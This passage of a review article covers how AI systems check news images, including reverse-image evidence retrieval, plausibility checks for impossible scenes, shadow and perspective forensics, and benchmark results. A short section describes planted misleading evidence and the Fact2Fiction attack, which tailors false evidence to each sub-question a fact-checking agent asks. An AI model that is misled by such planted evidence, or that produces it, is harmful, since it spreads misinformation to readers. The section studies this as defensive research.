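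Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,527 images, some generated for the test and others collected from the web, including some that fact-checkers had refuted. They blocked access to fact-checking websites. The best version of their small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a hit rate of 78.0% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9%, for a balanced accuracy of 79.1%. A larger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 81.6% with the same tools.

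They also counted how often a system both gave the right verdict and backed it with enough evidence. The table shows this separately for the two kinds of images.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Generated images: balanced accuracy | Generated images: right and well supported | Web images: balanced accuracy | Web images: right and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 61.1% | 1.3% | 74.5% | 3.5% |
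| Tools, no special training | 67.9% | 43.9% | 73.3% | 38.4% |
| Tools and training | 76.8% | 52.8% | 77.2% | 50.2% |

On web images, the tools and training together improved the model's verdicts by less than three points, but the model could now support about half of its answers with sufficient evidence, up from almost none. This matters to fact-checkers, who can't publish an unexplained guess. However, the measure of evidence isn't fully independent, because Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether the evidence was sufficient and had also helped to train the agent.

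Removing ordinary web search lowered the share of correct and well-supported answers from 52.3% to 35.9%, and removing image search lowered it to 40.0%. Either change lowered balanced accuracy by between four and five points.

### How the evidence fails

The most common problem is probably that a reverse image search finds nothing useful. In the 5Pils test, Google's reverse image search led to readable pages for only 66.2% of the pictures that fact-checkers had already shown to have earlier copies online. Tonglet and colleagues attribute this to using only one search engine, whereas a person would try others or search by keyword. Their program also couldn't read most social media posts.

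SNIFFER retrieved evidence for fewer than 60% of its examples, and adding that evidence raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 88.2% to 88.4%. That gain understates the value of outside information, because the system already used names suggested by Google, which had raised accuracy by about five points. When E2LVLM finds no text about a picture, it substitutes its own description. Because that description has no outside source, this part of the evidence check becomes a consistency check, and a user who sees only the verdict wouldn't know.

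A photograph taken an hour ago may have no earlier copy to find, whether its caption is true or false, so an empty search result supports neither conclusion. A program also can't easily distinguish a new picture from an old one that the search engine missed.

Another problem is that the copies may repeat the false caption. COVE doesn't filter out unreliable websites, and a viral falsehood can easily have more copies than the original. Publication dates help. If the flood photograph appears on a page from 2021, it can't show a flood in 2025, even if that page also names the wrong city. The date must be genuine, and it proves only that the picture existed by then, not when it was taken. A later copy proves much less, because the picture might already have been years old.

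A search may also return the fact check itself. This is useful to someone who wants to know whether a post is true, but in a test it reveals the answer and makes the system look better than it would be on a falsehood that nobody has checked yet. 5Pils excludes articles by other fact-checkers and pages published after the fact check from which each picture came, but some pages that reveal the answer still get through. For example, a picture of a building that collapsed in the 2023 earthquake in Turkey had circulated as damage from an earthquake in Kashmir, and the retrieved pages included a Hindi article explaining that the picture was not from Kashmir.

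Finally, the search may return similar but unrelated scenes. When Tonglet and colleagues examined COVE's errors on 5Pils-OOC, they traced 57% to incorrect facts and 37% to missing ones. Wikipedia entries that CLIP had wrongly matched to the picture were the largest source of incorrect facts and caused a third of all the errors. This never happened in their NewsCLIPpings sample, where most pictures come from Western countries. A page can also be about the right place but a different time. To check a picture of a museum opening, EviScene had to distinguish the opening from an earlier stage of construction.

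Irrelevant evidence can make a detector less accurate than it would be with no evidence. In *RED-DOT* (2023), a detector's accuracy on VERITE fell when it received unfiltered search results, at least with one of the four encoders tested. Training the detector to separate relevant from irrelevant evidence raised its accuracy to 76.9%, a relative improvement of 8.9% over the version with unfiltered evidence and 1.9% over the version with no evidence.

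### AI-rewritten news and planted evidence

Generative models can produce many variants of a news story by rewording the text or changing the picture. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects detectors in *Drifting Away from Truth*. They took 2,000 true and 2,000 false image-caption pairs from NewsCLIPpings, reworded captions with GPT-4o, and used an image generator to make new versions of the photographs with the same general content. They then ran a new search for each variant.

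They describe two effects. The model may misread the new version even though its meaning hasn't changed. The search may also return worse evidence, which they call "evidence-level drift", because a regenerated picture is no longer a copy of the one in the original article.

The table shows accuracy for three general models and three specialised systems. For the last column, the researchers also added misleading evidence written by GPT-4o.

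| System | Original pairs | Regenerated picture | Regenerated picture and planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 41.9% |

Regenerating the pictures lowered F1 by an average of 14.8 points. Rewording the caption had much less effect. It lowered the share of true posts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted by 5.5 points and changed the share for the other systems by less than two points.

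Much of the decline in performance came from false alarms. GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate rose from 24.4% to 64.3%, while its hit rate rose slightly. It is debatable whether these false alarms are mistakes. Li and colleagues count a regenerated picture with a true caption as real news, but a reader might well want a warning that a picture of volunteers fighting a bushfire is synthetic. However, the three specialised systems also caught fewer of the false posts, and the labels can't explain that. CMIE's hit rate, for example, fell from 88.2% to 72.1%.

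The researchers also found that mistakes on true posts came more often from misreading the post, and mistakes on false posts more often from poor evidence.

Planted evidence pushed three of the systems below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The researchers put the misleading text into the search results themselves, so the experiment measures how a system reacts to such text, not how easily an attacker could get a page to rank highly. Attackers can also tailor false evidence to the system they are targeting. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attack called Fact2Fiction, which writes false evidence for each of the smaller questions that a fact-checking agent breaks a claim into.

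### Old photographs and new synthetic images

An evidence check is easiest when the image is an old photograph whose original is indexed. The search only has to find the same picture, and one reliable page with an earlier date can be enough to disprove the caption. Finding the original can also expose an edited image by showing what changed, but the 5Pils researchers found that search results often didn't include the unaltered version.

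Li and colleagues' most difficult false posts combined an invented story with a picture generated from it. SNIFFER detected only 17.9% of these, compared with 78.3% when a similar invented story came with a real photograph. For CMIE, the figures were 23.1% and 75.1%. (The appendix labels these rows as reworded posts, but the collection's description fits only invented ones.) The generated picture matched the story closely, so it passed the consistency check, and because it was newly generated, there was no original for a search to find. The general models did better, with GPT-4o-mini detecting 64.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75.5%.

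EviScene's results are more encouraging. With tools and training, its balanced accuracy was almost the same on newly generated images as on images from the web. It could look up the event instead of the picture. For instance, an exhibition poster with the wrong details conflicts with the published schedule, even if nobody has posted that poster before. A misleading picture is therefore easier to expose if there are good records of the event or if the picture is indexed.

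| Picture posted with a false claim | What a search is likely to find | What could expose the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Old photograph, indexed | The same picture on an earlier page | The date or caption of that page |
| Old photograph, not indexed | Similar scenes | Other search engines, keywords, clues to the location |
| New photograph | No earlier copy | Other pictures and reports of the same event |
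| New synthetic image of a public event | No original | Schedules, official records, other reports |
| New synthetic image of a private event | No original and few records | Traces of generation, or mistakes in the scene |

Synthetic images can also become easier to expose as they age, because search engines can index them like any other picture once they have circulated. A fact-checker might then trace a picture like the one of the father in his wife's clothes back to its satirical source.

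The hardest pictures to check are new and show something that would leave no public record. An explosion at the Pentagon would produce thousands of other photographs within minutes, so if none appear, that is soon evidence that a picture of the explosion is fabricated. For a picture like the one of the robbed elderly couple, a lack of other photographs means very little, and an investigator may have only the picture to examine.

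## How a model is asked whether a scene is possible

When a picture has no earlier copy and the event left no records, an investigator can still use the image alone to judge whether the scene could exist. This plausibility check can expose a picture that nobody has seen before, but not a false caption on an authentic photograph.

Checking whether a scene is possible takes four steps. For the WHOOPS! picture of Albert Einstein with a smartphone, a model has to identify the man and the object, establish that he is holding it, retrieve the fact that he died long before anyone made smartphones, and state the conflict. If it identifies only an old man with a phone, it cannot detect the conflict, even if it has learned when Einstein died.

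Bitton-Guetta and colleagues tested perception and reasoning separately by having one model describe each strange picture and a language model explain, from the description alone, what was strange about it. When a person wrote the description instead, the explanations improved greatly but were still much worse than people's. The models were therefore weak at both perception and reasoning, at least in 2023.

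### Kinds of conflict

Researchers sort these conflicts in different ways. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues list 26 reasons a picture can be weird, while *RADAR* has only physics, biology and "others". *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) distinguishes anatomical, functional, physical and sociocultural faults. It also has a category for stylistic faults such as waxy skin, which concern how the picture looks rather than what it shows. Five kinds of conflict cover most of the examples in these works.

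| Kind of conflict | Example | What a program has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A mirror that shows different objects from those in front of it | How light, weight and motion behave |
| Biology | A man with three hands | How bodies grow and move |
| Function | A guitar with slack strings | How objects work |
| Social practice | People in bathing suits at a funeral | What people normally do |
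| Specific fact | Einstein with a smartphone | Dates, people, places and events |

Some of these conflicts are much stronger evidence than others that a scene is impossible. A mirror never shows the wrong objects, but someone could wear a bathing suit to a funeral, and anyone can photograph a badly strung guitar. *RADAR* includes both strong and weak evidence in its biology category, which groups people with extra hands with animals in the wrong habitat. A program that reports every oddity will therefore also flag pictures that are not counterfactual.

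### Asking a model directly

The simplest method is to show a vision-language model the picture and ask it a question. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) used this as a baseline in *Don't Fight Hallucinations, Use Them*, with the prompt "Is this unusual? Please explain briefly with a short sentence."

The wording matters, because a model could correctly answer "yes" for a moose on a tropical beach, which is unusual but possible.

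A longer prompt can direct the model to details it might otherwise skip. The prompt in *GenShield* (2026) is a checklist that scores structure and physics separately. Structure includes finger counts, the shape of pupils and the perspective of buildings. Physics includes the direction and hardness of shadows, reflections in water or eyes, and whether objects have weight and touch the ground. The final verdict, however, is whether the image is real or AI-generated.

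A model that is asked directly must do all four steps at once. If the answer is wrong, the user can't easily tell whether the model misread the picture or lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Contradictions among short statements

Rykov and colleagues' own method never asks whether the scene is possible. It relies on the tendency of vision-language models to describe strange pictures incorrectly, and works as follows:

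1. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, writes five different one-sentence facts about the picture.
2. A language model compares the statements in pairs. It scores how strongly one implies the other (entailment, E) and how strongly one contradicts the other (contradiction, C).
3. The program calculates 1.75 × E − 2 × C for each pair in both directions and adds the two results.
4. It divides the scores of the ten pairs into a high and a low group, and takes the average of the low group. A low average marks the picture as weird.

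If two statements agree, with E = 0.9 and C = 0.05 in both directions, their score is 2 × (1.575 − 0.1) = 2.95. If they conflict, with E = 0.05 and C = 0.8 in both directions, it is 2 × (0.0875 − 1.6) ≈ −3.03.

LLaVA's statements about a picture of a two-headed camel included one about "the camel" in the desert, one about "the camels" standing there, and one about a digitally manipulated image of a camel with two heads. The statements about a picture of an ordinary camel agreed with one another. When the statements about a picture included a hallucination (a detail not in the picture), the method classified the picture as weird 81% of the time.

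This method requires no list of natural laws, though Rykov and colleagues needed labelled pictures to choose the weights 1.75 and −2. It relies on the model making mistakes when it describes an impossible scene. If a better model correctly wrote five times that Einstein was holding a smartphone, the statements would agree and the method would wrongly classify the scene as possible. The method may therefore become less useful as models get better at describing pictures.

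### RADAR's verdict, box and reason

*RADAR* trains a vision-language model to output a verdict of "fake" or "real", the coordinates of a box around the suspicious area, and a reason. The researchers generated pictures with three diffusion models, kept those with obvious faults, and marked the faults by hand. For the verdict, they used ordinary photographs as the "real" examples.

Every impossible picture in the collection is synthetic and every possible one is a photograph, so a model could learn to reach the right verdict by detecting traces of image generation, without considering whether the scene is possible. The box and the reason are better evidence that the model found the fault.

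The researchers doubted that this model was enough on its own, because their examples covered only some of the faults a picture can have and adapting a language model to take images had weakened its reasoning. They therefore added ChatGPT-3.5. It could not take images, so the vision-language model describes the picture in detail, including where things are, and ChatGPT looks for anything illogical in the description.

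The program then combines ChatGPT's findings with five answers from the vision-language model. It removes boxes that largely duplicate one another and averages the remaining scores to reach a verdict, while ChatGPT refines the reasons.

ChatGPT can find a fault only if it appears in the description. One test picture showed a turtle with a lion's head. If the description had mentioned only a turtle, ChatGPT could not have found the fault. *RADAR* put a box precisely around the head, but its only explanation was that the turtle "looks unreal", so a fact-checker would know where to look but would still have to work out what was wrong.

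### AnomAgent's separate stages

Tan, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images*, divided the work into more steps. Their system, AnomAgent, uses the vision-language model GPT-4o in several roles, each with its own instructions:

1. **Objects.** It lists and describes every object and person. It does this several times with different prompts and keeps everything that it finds.
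2. **Attributes.** It examines each object's shape, structure and function, and people's anatomy.
3. **Relations.** It compares each object with the others, one at a time and together, and looks for impossible positions, unnatural contact and logical contradictions.
4. **Merging.** It combines findings that describe the same problem.
5. **Output.** It gives each remaining problem a name, a description of what is visible (the "phenomenon"), the reasoning and a severity score. The score runs from 0 for completely implausible to 100 for fully realistic, so a lower number means a more serious fault.

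This takes a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues used about 4.17 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to process 21,539 generated images, or roughly 194,000 tokens per image. They aimed to produce training data, not to check individual news pictures. Human annotators then reviewed each entry, and the researchers kept only the accepted ones. They then trained a much smaller model on these entries to write the whole list in response to one prompt.

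### Pipes on a shoulder

One of AnomAgent's published examples shows a person with two large pipes on one shoulder. The "phenomenon" is that the pipes rest there without visible support or grip, and that neither the jacket nor the person's posture shows their weight. The reasoning is that heavy pipes would compress the fabric, make the person lean, and roll off if no hand held them. The severity score is 15.

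The system could make an error as soon as it lists the objects. Cardboard tubes can look much like steel pipes but would hardly dent a jacket. A photograph doesn't show weight, so much of the later reasoning depends on a guess about the material. The system keeps what it finds in every pass, so a wrong guess in one pass can remain even if another pass gets the material right. Tan and colleagues also tell the model to report anomalies at this first stage, before it has a settled description of the scene.

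The instructions for examining attributes could introduce a different error. Their sample answer treats a glowing streetlight as an anomaly because no wires or batteries are visible, but a real streetlight's wiring normally runs inside the post and underground. A model that follows this example may assume that anything not visible in the image is missing.

The pipes entry seems to make this mistake when it relates the pipes to the person. The phenomenon mentions no *visible* grip, but the reasoning refers to a "lack of hand contact". If a hand is holding the pipes from behind, the first statement is true and the second is false. Unsupported pipes would probably roll off, as the entry reasons, but these pipes may be supported. The system also uses its findings about attributes when it examines relations, so a mistake about an attribute can carry over into its reasoning about a relation.

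Merging and formatting might remove the error, but the instructions make this less likely. The model must omit anomalies that are not visually apparent, but it must also include every anomaly from the earlier stages, at least in combined form, and be "persuasive". A weak finding can therefore end up with a confident explanation. No stage is devoted to finding an innocent explanation, such as a hand hidden from view.

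The severity score is hard to interpret too. In the instructions, a chair floating 30 centimetres above the ground has a score of 10, only slightly worse than the pipes. In another published example, which shows a chicken standing on a table during a medical consultation, AnomAgent gave the chicken's presence a score of 20 and the tablecloth 15, meaning that it rated the tablecloth as less realistic. These scores may help to sort a list, but they are not probabilities that a scene is impossible.

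As a last safeguard, human reviewers removed about a quarter of all entries. They might notice a hand that the model failed to detect, but only if it was visible in the image.

### Arguing for and against authenticity

Some newer models have to consider that an image may be real. In *FakeVLM-R1*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) started from their earlier detector, which caught nearly all synthetic images but also rejected many real photographs, often for invented reasons. They attributed the false rejections to training that focused on the flaws in fake images and taught the model little about real ones.

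The training set contains 50,000 images, including many real photographs, with descriptions of the lighting, reflections, materials and focus that make them physically plausible. Gemini drafted many of the descriptions, and human experts corrected them. A vision-language model first learned from these examples, then practised arguing both sides of each clue in a fixed form. It had to explain why the clue suggests a fake and how it could occur in a real photograph, or why it suggests a real photograph and how it could occur in a fake. A blurred background, for instance, could be an error by the image generator or the normal effect of a wide camera aperture.

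During practice, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward with five parts:

- whether the verdict is correct;
- whether the answer has the required format;
- whether it gives both sides for each clue;
- how logical another model judges the argument to be;
- its length, with shorter answers preferred when the verdict is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

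Training then favours answers that did better than the rest of their group. An answer with reward R has the advantage

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the last.

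In the pipes example, this format would at least make the model explain how a real photograph could look like this, and a hidden hand is an obvious explanation. But a model can get the reward for structure with a weak counterargument, and the reward for logic depends on another model's judgement. The method also needs many accurate descriptions of real photographs.

Zhu and colleagues use knowledge of what is possible to work out how a file was made, so the model's final answer is "real" or "fake" rather than "possible" or "impossible".

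### Calculating from shadows

All these designs depend on what a model has learned about the world. Geometric tests instead calculate whether parts of a picture fit together.

Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, explains the test for shadows. A point on a shadow, the point on the object that cast it and the light source all lie on one straight line. An ordinary camera lens keeps straight lines straight, so the three also line up in the photograph. If there is one light source, the lines from all the shadows must meet at its position in the picture, which may be far outside the frame.

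Suppose a picture shows a lamppost, a street sign and a car. The tip of the lamppost's shadow is at (0, 0) and the top of the lamppost is at (2, 5). The matching points for the sign are (6, 0) and (5, 5). The lines through these two pairs of points meet at (4, 10), so the light should be there. For the car, the shadow point is (8, 0) and the matching point on the car is (9, 5). The line through them passes through (10, 10), six units to the right of the light. If the sun is the only light source, someone has probably added the car.

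Two lines nearly always cross, so the test usually needs at least three. It is also often hard to tell which point on an object cast a given point of its shadow. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) solved this in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* by replacing each line with a wedge. An analyst marks a point in the shadow and draws a wedge from it wide enough to include every part of the object that could have cast that point. The light must then lie inside all the wedges.

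Each edge of a wedge gives the condition

n · (x − p) ≥ 0,

where x is the position of the light in the picture, p is the marked point, and n is an arrow at right angles to the edge, pointing into the wedge. A program searches for an x that satisfies all the conditions. To measure any conflict, it lets each condition fail by an amount s, so that n · (x − p) ≥ −s, and makes the total of these amounts as small as possible. If the total is zero, the shadows are compatible with one light. The program also tries the wedges in reverse, because a light behind the camera has its calculated position on the opposite side.

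Kee and colleagues applied this test to a photograph of the 1969 moon landing, whose shadows conspiracy theorists had called impossible, and found that one light source could account for all of them. Passing the test doesn't prove that a photograph is authentic, because a careful forger can also get the shadows right, and wide wedges allow many positions for the light. But the test has an advantage over most pixel-level forensics, since shadows keep their positions when a platform shrinks or compresses the picture.

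The test needs clear shadows, someone to mark them, and a single main light source. Farid warns that an indoor scene may have several lights, and that an analyst must first correct any lines the lens has bent. A calculated light position below the frame only means that the light was behind the camera, so it is not suspicious.

### Calculating from reflections

O'Brien and Farid presented a similar test for mirrors in *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*. The line from any point to its reflection in a flat mirror is at right angles to the glass, so all such lines are parallel in the scene. In a photograph, they must converge on one point, as railway tracks do.

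Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, gives the underlying formula. A point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the camera, appears in the picture at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length of the lens. Now move from that point along a line with direction (a, b, c). After t steps, the horizontal position in the picture is

f(X + ta) / (Z + tc),

which approaches fa/c as t grows. The vertical position approaches fb/c in the same way. Neither limit depends on the starting point, so all lines with the same direction converge on (fa/c, fb/c). If c is zero, the lines don't recede from the camera and they remain parallel in the picture.

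To apply this rule to a reflection, an analyst needs a flat mirror and several points that are recognisable both in the scene and in the mirror. The rule also applies to the parallel edges of a building or a tiled floor. Image generators still break it. *ControlVP* (2025) describes buildings from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1 whose parallel lines converge on several inconsistent points. According to *Fill My Mirror* (2026), physically consistent reflections are also still an unsolved problem for generators.

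### Between recall and calculation

Vision-language models do not seem to do this geometry reliably on their own. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, took real photographs and mirrored one object together with its shadow, leaving the background unchanged. Most of the models they tested could tell which way a visible shadow pointed, but most did little better than guessing when they had to choose between the correct picture and the mirrored one.

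The researchers then had a vision-language model prompt an image generator to draw the shadow that the scene implied. The vision-language model identified the direction of the drawn shadow, which worked better than having it judge the scene directly. Image generators make geometric errors, but these matter less here because the test needs only a rough direction, such as left or right, whereas an exact test needs every line to meet at the same point.

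*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) trains classifiers on geometric information instead. One receives only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only the straight lines in the picture, and a third only a map of its perspective. None receives the original pixels, so they can't rely on noise or texture. No analyst has to mark points, but the classifiers need labelled examples, and they output a learned score rather than a proof that no single light source fits the shadows.

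Checking the geometry of shadows and reflections tests only part of physics. The shadows of the two pipes, for example, could all be consistent with the same sun whether or not a hand was holding the pipes from behind. The check also can't detect other kinds of conflict, such as a chicken in a clinic or a smartphone in Einstein's hand.

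## How well models find impossible scenes

Vision-language models can usually tell a strange picture from an ordinary one. They do worse at describing a strange scene exactly, naming the physical rule it breaks, or finding a purely geometric error. Some of their better scores come from tests that a program could pass without checking whether the scene is possible.

### Telling strange pictures from ordinary ones

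Much of the later work starts from WHOOPS!, the 2023 collection that includes Einstein with a smartphone. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues added ordinary counterparts for 100 of its strange pictures, such as Einstein with a notebook. A model receives one picture at a time and labels it weird or normal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A strength of the design is that both pictures in each pair are synthetic, so traces of image generation can't reveal the answer.

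BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, was right 50% of the time without training for the task. After training on examples from WHOOPS!, its largest version reached 73%. A majority vote of three people reached 92%, although all three agreed on only 70% of the pictures.

Explaining what was strange proved much harder. Human judges accepted 27% of the trained model's explanations and 95% of those written by people. When the language model GPT-3 was given a description of the picture written by a person instead of a machine, the share of its explanations that were accepted rose from 33% to 68%, and its accuracy at labelling pictures rose from 59% to 74%.

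Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested newer systems on 102 of the WHOOPS! pairs and on their own larger collection, WEIRD. To make WEIRD, they gave GPT-4o examples from WHOOPS!, had it write captions for new pairs of normal and strange scenes, and generated the pictures with the image generator DALL-E 3. They kept 824 of about 2,000 pictures after removing those that didn't match their captions or had other faults.

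They also built a classifier called TLG. Like the group's contradiction method, it starts from short facts that LLaVA generates about a picture, but it turns each fact into a vector. A small trained network then weights the facts and predicts whether together they describe a strange scene. For a picture of a man vacuuming a beach, the fact that he was using a vacuum cleaner there scored 2.38, while a fact about the machine's colour scored −0.25.

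| | WHOOPS! | WEIRD |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| TLG, trained | 73.5% | 87.6% |
| BLIP-2 (largest version), trained | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Contradiction method | 72.6% | not tested |

The WHOOPS! scores of the last three systems are too close to rank. TLG leads the contradiction method by only two of the 204 pictures. GPT-4o leads TLG by 13, which is more convincing, and GPT-4o had no training on the collection.

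TLG scores higher than people on WEIRD, but this doesn't mean it is better at telling what is possible. WEIRD labels a picture as strange if GPT-4o generated its caption as a strange one, so the human score measures how often people agree with that label. Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, reused 814 items from WEIRD and found a similar human score of 85%. TLG may have learned some patterns specific to GPT-4o or DALL-E 3, but these can't explain most of its success, because it still scored 83.1% on WEIRD when trained only on WHOOPS!.

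LLaVA's descriptions of strange pictures also sometimes included words such as "digital", "artistic" or "rendering". Rykov and colleagues report that when one of these words appeared, the contradiction method labelled the picture "weird" 76% of the time. This did little harm on WHOOPS!, where every picture is synthetic and such words were mostly a response to something odd in the picture. On a news feed, the same words could describe an illustration of an ordinary scene.

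Both collections also label unusual but possible scenes as strange, such as the man vacuuming a beach. GPT-4o's score of about 80% therefore doesn't show that it can tell counterfactual images from photographs of eccentric behaviour.

### Reading a strange scene correctly

Strange scenes are easy for models to misread. A model that has seen thousands of camels in deserts may answer "desert" when asked where a camel is, even if the picture shows it somewhere else. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a test that measures this problem. GPT-4.1 wrote captions for scenes such as a purple lion or a floating piano, and an image generator drew the scenes. Five people then removed pictures that didn't match their captions and corrected questions that gave away their own answers.

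Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions about the kind, colour and number of objects, how two objects relate in space, whether an object is unusual, and what is most unusual about the picture. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six correctly.

| | Strange pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.0% | 92.0% |
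| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.0% | 85.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 36.9% | 79.2% |

GPT-4.1's 60% is the share of pictures for which it answered every question correctly. The paper's abstract calls this its accuracy, which makes the model look worse than it was. The published percentages fit a collection of 783 pictures with six questions each, and GPT-4.1 answered all six correctly for 470 of them. If it made only one mistake on each of the other 313, it answered 93% of the individual questions correctly, though the true figure could be lower.

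A change in the questions also explains part of the drop from ordinary to strange pictures. For ordinary pictures, Lin and colleagues replaced the question about the strangest feature with one about common sense. Models averaged more than 95% correct on that question even when shown only random noise, so it barely tested vision. But the other five questions stayed the same, and one easy question probably can't explain a drop of 26 to 45 points across the eight models.

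GPT-4.1 scored 59–62% on wrong settings, odd attributes, impossible sizes and broken physical laws, but only 45% on objects in an impossible state or with the wrong function, such as a burning ice cube. All four commercial models did worst on this last group, though it appears to have contained only 110 pictures, judging by the percentages.

### Finding the faulty area

*RADAR* introduced STSF, a collection that tests whether a program can also locate the fault in an image. It has 358 generated pictures with visible errors, such as a traffic light with four colours, and 968 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The RADAR system, which combines a vision-language model with ChatGPT-3.5, had to score each image for fakeness and draw a box around anything impossible.

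The measure for the first task is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty picture gets a higher fake score than a randomly chosen photograph. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Method | What it examines | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | The scene, through a trained vision-language model and ChatGPT | 81.4% |
| RIGID | Numerical representations of the image | 78.4% |
| DIRE | How closely a diffusion model can reconstruct the image | 71.2% |

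RIGID and DIRE are forensic detectors and don't test whether a scene makes sense, yet RIGID came within three points of RADAR. In STSF, only the faulty pictures are synthetic, so any of these scores could be partly due to traces of generation. A fairer test would include synthetic pictures of possible scenes, as WHOOPS! does.

The lead over RIGID is also small given how few images were tested. Even if the test had used the whole collection, chance could have moved each score by about three points in either direction. The test used fewer images than that, but the exact number is unclear because *RADAR* lists 843 images for training and 1,157 for testing, a total of 674 more than the collection contains.

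The boxes are better evidence that RADAR had found something wrong with the scene. RADAR beat two conventional object detectors by more than 20 points at drawing them, although a box needed an overlap of only 0.3 with a person's box to count as correct. Adding ChatGPT improved the boxes and explanations by more than 10%.

Without ChatGPT, the vision-language model did badly on kinds of error it had not been trained on. When it trained only on some kinds, such as physics or biology, it learned particular faults such as extra hands rather than a general sense of what is possible. ChatGPT made the results more stable across kinds of error, but it missed a tennis player's extra limbs because the written description left them out.

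### Listing and explaining every fault

AnomReason is much larger, with 21,533 generated images, about half of them for testing. Tan and colleagues built it with AnomAgent, their system for examining a picture in stages. A model has to list all the faults in each image, describing what is visible and why it is implausible. A program compares this list with a reference list.

Two descriptions of the same fault rarely use identical words, so the program measures their similarity with BERTScore, which compares vectors that represent the words. A listed fault can match one reference fault if their similarity reaches a threshold, and the program repeats the matching at thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. SemF1 is the resulting F1 averaged over images and thresholds. Tan and colleagues also tested whether models could tell generated images from real photographs.

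| Model | SemF1 for faults | Accuracy, generated or real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 87.8% |
| AnomReasonor-7B | 0.50 | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.41 | 77.6% |
| o3 | 0.40 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.38 | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | 85.7% |

GPT-4o probably scored so much higher than its successor, GPT-5, because GPT-4o wrote the reference lists. Human reviewers could accept or reject each entry, but they couldn't add faults that GPT-4o had missed. If GPT-5 found a real fault that wasn't on the list, the program would count it as an error.

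This may have hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro most. Under the paper's formulas, the model's combination of scores is possible only if it often listed more faults than the reference did. Some of the extra faults may have been false alarms and others real, and SemF1 can't distinguish between them.

Matching by similarity also favours models that write like GPT-4o. The reference entry for the man with pipes on his shoulder includes the phrase "visible stabilization or grip", which it says is lacking. A model that wrote "nothing is holding the tubes up" would make the same point but might score lower than one that repeated GPT-4o's phrases. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the accepted entries produced AnomReasonor-7B and raised SemF1 from 0.38 to 0.50, above the score of a Qwen model ten times its size. The model probably learned to find more faults, but it also learned the style of the answers.

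AnomReasonor-7B also learned some poor judgements. In a published example, it reported the blue court and the green wall behind it as a fault in a generated picture of a tennis court, although many real courts look like this.

GPT-4o's lead may not be entirely due to the reference lists, since it also beat GPT-5 by more than 12 points at telling generated images from real ones, and it didn't write the labels for that test. But that test measures how well a model recognises synthetic images, and a synthetic image can show a possible scene. Tan and colleagues also give no score for people writing their own lists, so it's hard to know whether 0.51 is good.

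### Breaking one physical rule at a time

Researchers who build a scene with computer graphics know exactly what is wrong with it, which avoids disputed answers. For *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026), Esfahani, Salem and colleagues rendered 500 simple scenes with objects such as spheres and boxes in a room. Each scene has one clean version and ten versions that each break a physical rule, for a total of 5,500 images. In one version an object floats, in another its shadow is missing, and in another a mirror shows a different object.

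They trained three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 300 of the scenes. A model had to decide whether an image was clean, name any violation, draw a box around it and explain it. On new scenes of the same kind, the three models' macro-F1 for naming the violation was 64.0%, 67.8% and 66.0%. (The average covers 11 labels, the ten violations and "clean".)

Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here, because ten of every eleven images contain a violation. Before training, LLaVA correctly classified 88.4% of images as clean or containing a violation, but it flagged 98% of the clean images along with 97% of the violations. After training, it flagged 14.2% of the clean images and 99.6% of the violations.

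Esfahani and colleagues then tested LLaVA on two harder sets. One had new objects, materials and lighting. The other kept the familiar appearance, but each violation was produced by a method the model hadn't seen in training.

| Test | Naming the violation (macro-F1) | Clean or not (macro-F1) | Overlap of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes of the same kind | 64.0% | 94.8% | 60.5% |
| New objects, materials and lighting | 52.4% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
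| New method of producing the violation | 40.8% | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| People, on scenes of the first kind | 82.0% | 96.0% | 74.0% |

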